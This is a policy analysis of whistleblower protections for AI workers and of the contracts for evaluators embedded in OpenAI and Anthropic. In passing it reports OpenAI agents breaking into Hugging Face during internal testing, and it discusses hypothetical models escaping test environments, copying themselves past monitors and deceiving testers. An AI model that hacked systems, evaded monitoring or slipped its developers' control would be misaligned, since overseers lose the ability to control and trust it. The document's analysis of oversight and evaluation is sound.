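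| Which concerns qualify | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Breaches of any law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Same as California | Danger from a catastrophic risk, defined more narrowly | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Supervisor, usually first; then public bodies | California's list plus the state emergency agency | Managers and an internal channel; no outside body named | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases |
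| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Jury trial, job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | No private lawsuit under this act | Attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation | Set by national law |
| Contractors | No | Individuals, yes | No | Not named | Yes |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI wrote that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, though the number has probably grown since. At any developer SB 53 covers, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency that the developer has broken SB 53. For example, an employee could report that the company made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report an incident or ignored its own published safety framework. Only "covered employees" are also protected when they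 report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that this term could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

California uses the same employee-friendly standard of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley. A court can grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, but it must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding. An appeal does not suspend the order. For an engineer facing years of litigation, getting the job back early could be worth more than damages later. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer.

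Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who reported every month and show the reports and responses every quarter to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger to be protected against retaliation. If the company works out who reported an honest but poorly supported worry, that person could therefore lose their job and have no claim under the act. SB 53 does not forbid the company from trying to identify them, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel.

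Illinois's new AI act is weaker than the state's older whistleblower law. It bans retaliation against covered employees but rules out private lawsuits, and its list of penalties does not mention retaliation. The general Whistleblower Act, which the legislature strengthened through *HB5561* in 2024, already protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The law firm Levin & Perconti puts the penalties under that act at up to $20,000, on top of damages. An Illinois engineer who loses a job would therefore usually sue under the general act. The AI act mainly adds the internal reporting channel and a ban on contracts that silence covered employees. It also exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, which seems to be a drafting error because the whistleblower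 protections are in section 20.

Connecticut's law forbids developers to make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation. Read literally, it does not cover a manager who retaliates without one, although the state's older whistleblower law may still help the employee.

The EU directive protects the widest group, including self-employed contractors, people who work for a contractor or supplier, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at their own jobs. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not protect family members, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it covers only reports of breaches. Each member state also has its own version, and an engineer dismissed in San Francisco could struggle to use any of these.

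No state law in the table explicitly protects workers who report problems to a journalist or a nonprofit evaluator. So even if the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had given an outside safety group a genuine warning, these laws might not have helped them.

### Three federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with a group of three Republican and three Democratic senators, according to LawAI. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues compared the three in August 2026. They considered Grassley's bill the strongest and thought the defense bill gave it the best chance of reaching a vote.

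| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defense bill amendment | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees | Employees and contractors | People the company pays |
| Which concerns qualify | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Nearly the same | Concerns based on a reasonable belief |
| To whom | People inside or outside the company | People inside or outside the company | People inside or outside the company |
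| Remedy | Labor Department complaint, then federal court; job back, double back pay, damages | Similar | A claim the company cannot force into arbitration |
| Contractors | Doubtful for contracted evaluators | Yes | Only if paid |
| Status in late August 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Proposed, not passed | Draft |

Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December. Grassley's own bill lapses in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

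As under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees would first file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could then present the case to a jury, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The group, which campaigns for the bill, says employees would have at least three years to file, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that employees could not sign these rights away in a contract.

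### "Catastrophic" and "substantial and specific"

Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and also that it results from a "catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk has three parts, and a danger must meet all of them:

- It could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
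- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, a model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose an employee reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice likely to kill 200 people one at a time. The risk would fall outside the definition because the deaths would not come from a single incident, and probably also because it involves none of the listed kinds of conduct. A cyberattack of any size is also outside the definition if a person directs it with a model's help. LawAI observes that the wording seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* says a New Jersey bill would set the threshold at 25 deaths, but employees would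 still have to estimate deaths before they knew whether they could report a risk.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" sets no numerical threshold. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. But before New York rewrote section 740 in 2022, judges routinely dismissed claims that involved no specific danger to public health, according to a New York state court decision. KMM's *New York Appellate Courts Rule on "Whistleblower" Law* (1995) reports that a threat to one person's safety was not enough either. LawAI reads New York's current law as covering serious harm to even one person. That may be right, but a judge could disagree because the law still refers to "public" health or safety.

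The difference matters before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 10 percent chance each year that a model will get out of its test environment, and that one escape in 200 would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in 2,000. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no numerical threshold, so the engineer could be right about both estimates and still not know whether the act applies. The other standard is easier to apply, because the engineer can point to the 10 percent chance that a model will start breaking into strangers' computers. The company's lawyer might reply that a break-in threatens property and not public safety, but Grassley's bill would weaken that reply by including national security.

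### A warning about an insecure test environment

Suppose this engineer helps maintain the test environment at a large developer. Managers hear the warning and refuse to delay the tests, so the engineer writes to the state attorney general. No model has escaped and nobody has been hurt. The company finds out about the letter and fires the engineer.

In California, the engineer probably counts as a covered employee but would have to argue that the possible disaster is large enough to qualify. Reporting that the company is not following its own safety framework would be safer. Large developers' frameworks must describe how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the framework promises secure test environments and the company does not provide them, the company has broken the law, and any employee can report it. A vague framework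 gives employees much less to report, so a developer that makes precise commitments also gives its staff more protection.

The engineer would have a good claim in New York, partly because of the earlier warning to managers. Employees who go to a public body must normally first try in good faith to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025). They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if they reasonably expect the company to destroy evidence, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act.

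Illinois's general law has no such step for reports to government agencies, and a good-faith belief in the danger is enough. Of the four states, Illinois probably gives the engineer the strongest position.

The engineer's case would be hardest to make in Connecticut, where the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out escape from control. The engineer would have to foresee what the model might do after escaping, such as a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could collect $1,000 from the company if it had broken the act.

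In Europe, the result depends on whether the weak environment breaches the AI Act. The engineer could reasonably argue that it does, because the act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity.

AI companies often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations, according to LawAI. If the engineer is a freelance contractor and the company ends the contract, SB 53 doesn't protect them unless a court decides that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract is really an employee, which LawAI thinks is possible. Illinois's general law also excludes independent contractors, according to Hibbler's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*. New York's law covers individual contractors who have no employees, and the defense bill amendment would extend similar protection to the whole country.

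If someone works for an evaluation organization that the developer has hired, the developer could retaliate by ending the organization's contract, and the organization could then dismiss the employee to win the client back. New York's law protects reports about a practice "of the employer", but the insecure environment belongs to the client. The clause on danger in Illinois's general act has the same limit.

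Employees who report lawbreaking may have better protection. From January 2027, Illinois employers may not retaliate against an employee who reports "any violation" of the AI act, a phrase that does not seem limited to the employer's own violations. California's general law may work similarly. If so, an evaluation organization's employee who reports that a developer broke the act could have a retaliation claim against the organization. Neither law gives the organization a claim against the developer for canceling its contract. LawAI says that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation.

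The EU directive protects people who work for contractors and also the organizations that employ them, and it lists ending a contract early as an example of retaliation. In the United States, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warned that even Grassley's bill might not cover evaluators hired to test frontier models.

### What legislators took out

California's SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower bill. The title of its March 2025 version mentioned only a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

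The final text supports the complaint about eligibility, since it leaves out contractors and most employees outside safety work. But "illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 created new duties for California companies, and every employee can report violations of those duties under the general law. Before 2026, an employee who knew that a company's safety claims were false would often have had no violation to report.

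New York went further and removed its protections altogether. The original RAISE Act had a section covering employees, contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Cooley places the removal in the act's final revision, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier amendment. Employees and individual contractors lost fairly little, because they can still use section 740. Subcontractors, which could have included some evaluation organizations' staff, probably lost the most.

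### Gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but find three gaps in them.

The bills would protect people only after they have spoken up. They would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking employees to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to ban the agreements themselves, as the SEC does for agreements that impede tips to it. California and Illinois already forbid developers to enter into contracts that block covered employees from making protected reports. Congress could copy that clause and apply it to everyone.

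The bills also leave out unpaid testers, such as academics and volunteer red teamers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes the same point about volunteers. The SEC's program, which has paid outsiders awards for years, shows that Congress can include them. But awards are easier to extend than protection against dismissal, because outsiders have no job to restore. Congress would have to decide whether closing a researcher's account counts as retaliation, which the bills do not address.

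The third gap concerns equity. A court might not treat taking back someone's shares as retaliation, and it might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues say one sentence in the bill would remove the doubt about taking back shares. That sentence should probably also cover exclusion from company-run share sales, which OpenAI's former employees also feared.

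### Trade secrets, security and weak claims

Employers have legitimate reasons to want narrower laws. An engineer who reports an insecure test environment may reveal how a model works or how to break into the company. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh disclosure against trade secrets, but concludes that Grassley's bill protects more people than SB 53 while respecting companies' interests.

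California reduces the risk of a leak by restricting how reports are shared, without reducing the number of people who may report. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The public cannot obtain reports through records requests. Some risk remains, because a state office that holds detailed accounts of weaknesses at AI companies would be an attractive target for spies.

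Under a broad standard, employees who disagree with a product decision may also bring weak claims. New York lets a judge order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact. That discourages frivolous lawsuits, but an employee with a new kind of AI concern cannot easily predict what a judge will consider baseless. The state laws offer no rewards, so people have less reason to invent a danger than under the SEC's program.

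Connecticut's main business group, CBIA, raised a different objection in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*. It questioned the need for AI-specific rules when existing law already protected employees who raised public safety concerns, and it worked with lawmakers to limit the new provisions. Illinois offers some support for this objection, since the state's general law protects more people than its AI act does and lets them sue. But most states have no such law, and general statutes normally do not require an anonymous channel to the company's directors.

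All the state laws that protect reports of danger have a more serious weakness, which is that an engineer could report a danger correctly and keep their job, yet the company could continue the tests. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The emergency office that receives incident reports also has no clear power to make a company change its plans.

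### Use of the laws so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual summary, without names, of the reports received from covered employees. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have little way to know whether anyone has used the new protection. Connecticut's developers have until January 1, 2027, to set up their internal channels.

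New York has been the most active in asking for tips. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. The appeal was open to any worker with inside knowledge and named no company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James cited the RAISE Act, which her office will enforce from January 2027, and the state's data security law. Her office also said it could pursue hacking, including violations of the CFAA, so it might be able to act against a developer whose agents break into another company's servers.

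Workers who respond to the appeal by going straight to the portal, without first telling a supervisor, may lose the protection of section 740 if the company later identifies them, unless an exception applies. A worker who wants legal protection as well as anonymity should usually raise the problem inside the company first and keep a record of doing so, although this makes it easier for the company to guess who sent the tip.

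## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An evaluation organization that loses a developer's business over an unwelcome finding has little recourse under American law, so its protection has to come mainly from its contract with the developer. The contract also determines what the organization may tell the public. These terms matter most for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company and can examine its internal systems.

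Until recently, outside organizations mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, gave several reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a check just before release would have come too late.

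Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research later spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behavior (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In September 2026 the heads of several companies promised more permanent access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

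### What a contract can allow or forbid

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a developer's monitors missed a model's attempt to copy itself. If the developer can veto the report, the public may never hear about it. If the developer can only redact the report, it will still come out, but perhaps without the evidence needed to convince readers. It is worse if the evaluator can't disclose the redactions, because readers will then assume the evidence was thin. The best terms for an evaluator let the developer read a draft and point out errors, but not change the conclusions.

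A contract can also protect the evaluator by authorizing the tests, as safe harbors do for outside researchers, and by limiting confidentiality to a defined list of secrets. It can guarantee access until the report is published, so the developer cannot stop the work at the first bad result.

METR obtained some of these terms for a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The four companies shared their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. They saw a draft a week ahead as a courtesy, but none had the right to approve the final publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

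But a footnote to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes several concessions. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and said it stood by its conclusions.

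The right to leave quietly is probably the most damaging of these concessions. If six companies join a study and the two with the worst results drop out, readers see four acceptable companies and think the industry is safer than it is. Nobody has suggested that this happened in METR's study, but readers had no way to rule it out.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It covers the evaluator's independence, access to the system, freedom to publish and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist.

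On independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, such as owning shares in the developer or a competitor. The checklist also asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The AEF-1 checklist gives readers a common way to compare arrangements that companies and evaluators negotiate in private. METR completed the checklist for its study of the four companies, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has promised to use the standard for its work at OpenAI. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that wants better terms still has to persuade the developer to grant them.

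### The five conditions in the September letter

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signers welcomed the companies' pledges and set out five conditions for making them credible:

- **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it and do not tie payment to its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
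- **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organization and lets them explain publicly where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk to the board without a filter. Companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions.
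- **Access.** Evaluators can see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and can talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

The signers' fourth condition is reasonable protection against retaliatory litigation, along with funding mechanisms that let evaluators trust they will "remain funded" after a harsh report. They do not say what either should look like.

A developer could create a legal safe harbor for invited testers by waiving any legal claim based on an evaluator's conclusions and keeping only the right to sue over a real leak. The developer would lose little, since it could still protect its designs and its customers' data.

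Funding is harder to protect, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator can decline to renew its contract. A developer could, however, agree to a contract of several years that it can end early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. It could also promise not to pressure the evaluator's donors or other clients to drop it. Evaluators that take no money from developers still need these protections, because donors have less reason to support an organization that has lost its access.

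### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table below draws on OpenAI's description, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, test results and monitoring systems |
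| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

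The projects are short. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment. METR has preliminarily agreed to a second project on OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its project with OpenAI. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a company that refuses a reasonable request should at least expect publicity.

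OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including those results.

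This restriction conflicts with a main reason for embedding evaluators, which is that a model can be dangerous before its release. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its testers far more often than the released ones, OpenAI's overseers would learn this and the committee could act on it, but the public would not know about the finding or whether the committee had acted.

Apollo Research can publish two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal, and calls this "meta-transparency".

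Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If the monitor's records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has no records and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

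OpenAI has a fair reason for that rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or may repeat a rumor. But OpenAI also approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee who is not on the list therefore cannot use the evaluators as a confidential channel. After OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with outside safety groups, few employees would want the company to know they had approached Apollo.

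If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact there. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise the matter with the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Transluce's terms mention no outside arbitrator.

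OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period requires people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Its effectiveness depends on how long the wait is and whether it applies in both directions. A two-year wait might discourage an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI, but a one-month wait would hardly do so.

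### The pilot against the letter and Altman's pledge

The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described meet some of the letter's conditions much better than others.

| The letter's condition | OpenAI's pilot | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tied to findings; full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, except for redactions and internal-only models | Partly |
| Several organizations with different expertise | Four, each with its own subject | Yes |
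| Freedom to describe terms and access | Both can describe their conditions and limits | Yes |
| Redactions only for a limited time and for critical interests | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information generally | Partly |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can go to a board committee, which receives its full report | Mostly |
| Protection from lawsuits and lost funding | None in Transluce's published terms | No |
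| The same access as senior risk assessors | Selected models and records; OpenAI rules on further requests | No |
| Candid one-to-one talks with staff | Free conversation only with approved employees | Partly |

The pilot gives evaluators far less access than Altman pledged. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

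Access to Slack is a reasonable test of what "employee-like" means. An evaluator with a list of approved documents can check what the company already thinks is important. Someone who reads the daily messages might notice that engineers keep complaining about a broken monitor that no official document mentions. OpenAI excluded all Slack channels. A company could fairly exclude some, because full access would also expose private conversations and unrelated business secrets.

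Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the program was good news because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, which the companies signed with President Trump in September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge, and hoped he was wrong.

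OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The company had signaled tighter terms soon after Altman's promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on September 22 the company published principles that would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A delay for repairs makes sense when a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard, but less so when the report finds that the company ignored its own rules, because the company can't patch a past violation.

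A first project also lets both sides find out whether the security arrangements work, so six weeks of limited access does not prove bad faith. Transluce's planned return in 2027 will be a better test of OpenAI's good faith, because by then OpenAI can no longer justify limits on access by saying that the arrangement is new.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic acted earlier and gave one evaluator, METR, more access. In October, it announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information.

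Anthropic reasonably argues that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. It therefore embeds outside evaluators, who can see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. By mid-October it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

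Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet those criteria, but it also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. It would therefore struggle to meet the letter's stricter condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with an AI company.

### What METR could say about evidence it could not show

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under two very different agreements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the October announcement. The newer terms applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

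| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment and review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models that act against their developer's intentions | AI that speeds up Anthropic's own research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
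| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

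The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this without seeing the examples, but they do learn that the omitted evidence made the monitoring look worse. Withholding an embarrassing example may therefore not stop readers from learning what it implies.

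METR could say much less about its evidence in November. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information. It was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might disagree.

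Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto. It redacted a great deal when it did not, because METR had seen far more sensitive material by November. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. A more useful measure is whether the evaluator can say that its conclusions depend on the missing evidence, as METR could.

METR's criticism began before Anthropic gave it this access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of model users that was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and wording. Anthropic still invited METR into its offices five months later, so this critical review did not end the relationship.

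### Influence without threats

A company can influence an evaluator without threatening it. As an invented example, suppose continued access is worth $1 million a year to an evaluation organization, and including one blunt sentence in a report is worth $20,000 to it. If the organization sees more than a 2 percent chance that it will lose the next invitation over that sentence, deleting it is the sensible choice. The company may have no intention of withdrawing access and may never learn that the sentence existed.

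Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the whole field has this kind of problem. He says that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He cites the head of one evaluation group, who had worked at OpenAI, at a charity linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with donations) and at several research groups with similar funding. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspect those companies.

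In a second essay, Bak-Coleman examined AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist covers only people who currently work for the developer, so it misses those who recently left or are discussing a job. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, but the checklist entry of no simultaneous employment was still correct. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which then listed him as a contributor to a report assessing OpenAI. The scientific journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

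AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but not the developer's competitors. This could matter for evaluators like Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now evaluates OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not exclude Goodfire. According to a report in *The Information* that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but evaluating a possible buyer is still awkward. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

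Gyges makes a more personal version of the argument about METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR was also working in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, so Amodei's comparison of METR to them overstates METR's power.

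The evaluators can answer some of these criticisms. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its income comes from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. The test in its conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman found the discussions about jobs in METR's own disclosures, which went further than the AEF-1 question required.

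Evaluators also need people who understand how frontier models are built, and most of those people have worked at AI companies or know others who do. Banning everyone with these ties would leave few people who could spot a misleading test. Heart specialists who write treatment guidelines face a similar shortage. Bak-Coleman notes that their professional bodies let an expert with a relevant industry tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, METR could let someone who recently worked at OpenAI explain OpenAI's systems while colleagues decide what to conclude.

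METR's published criticism makes it unlikely that the companies control its conclusions. But the footnote about omitted claims and uncontested redactions shows that the relationship did affect smaller choices, which is consistent with hopes of future access. An organization with a reputation to protect will probably report a major danger, but it may soften a minor criticism that would annoy its host. The cumulative effect could be large, because risk reports consist mostly of minor judgments, but nobody has measured it.

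### Changing who pays, chooses and grants access

Independent funding would solve part of the problem. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and trustees from outside the industry could award grants for several years at a time. No company could then end an evaluator's funding in response to a report. Governments could also pay, as Britain and the EU already do for a small part of METR's work, though a new government could cut that funding. But METR takes no money from developers and still worries about its relationships with them, so funding alone cannot remove the pressure. The fund would also have to influence who gets access to AI systems.

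An independent clearinghouse could accredit evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not choose the friendliest one. A company could reject an individual on security grounds, but would have to give the clearinghouse its reasons. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report about one developer would still receive its next assignment from the same list as everyone else.

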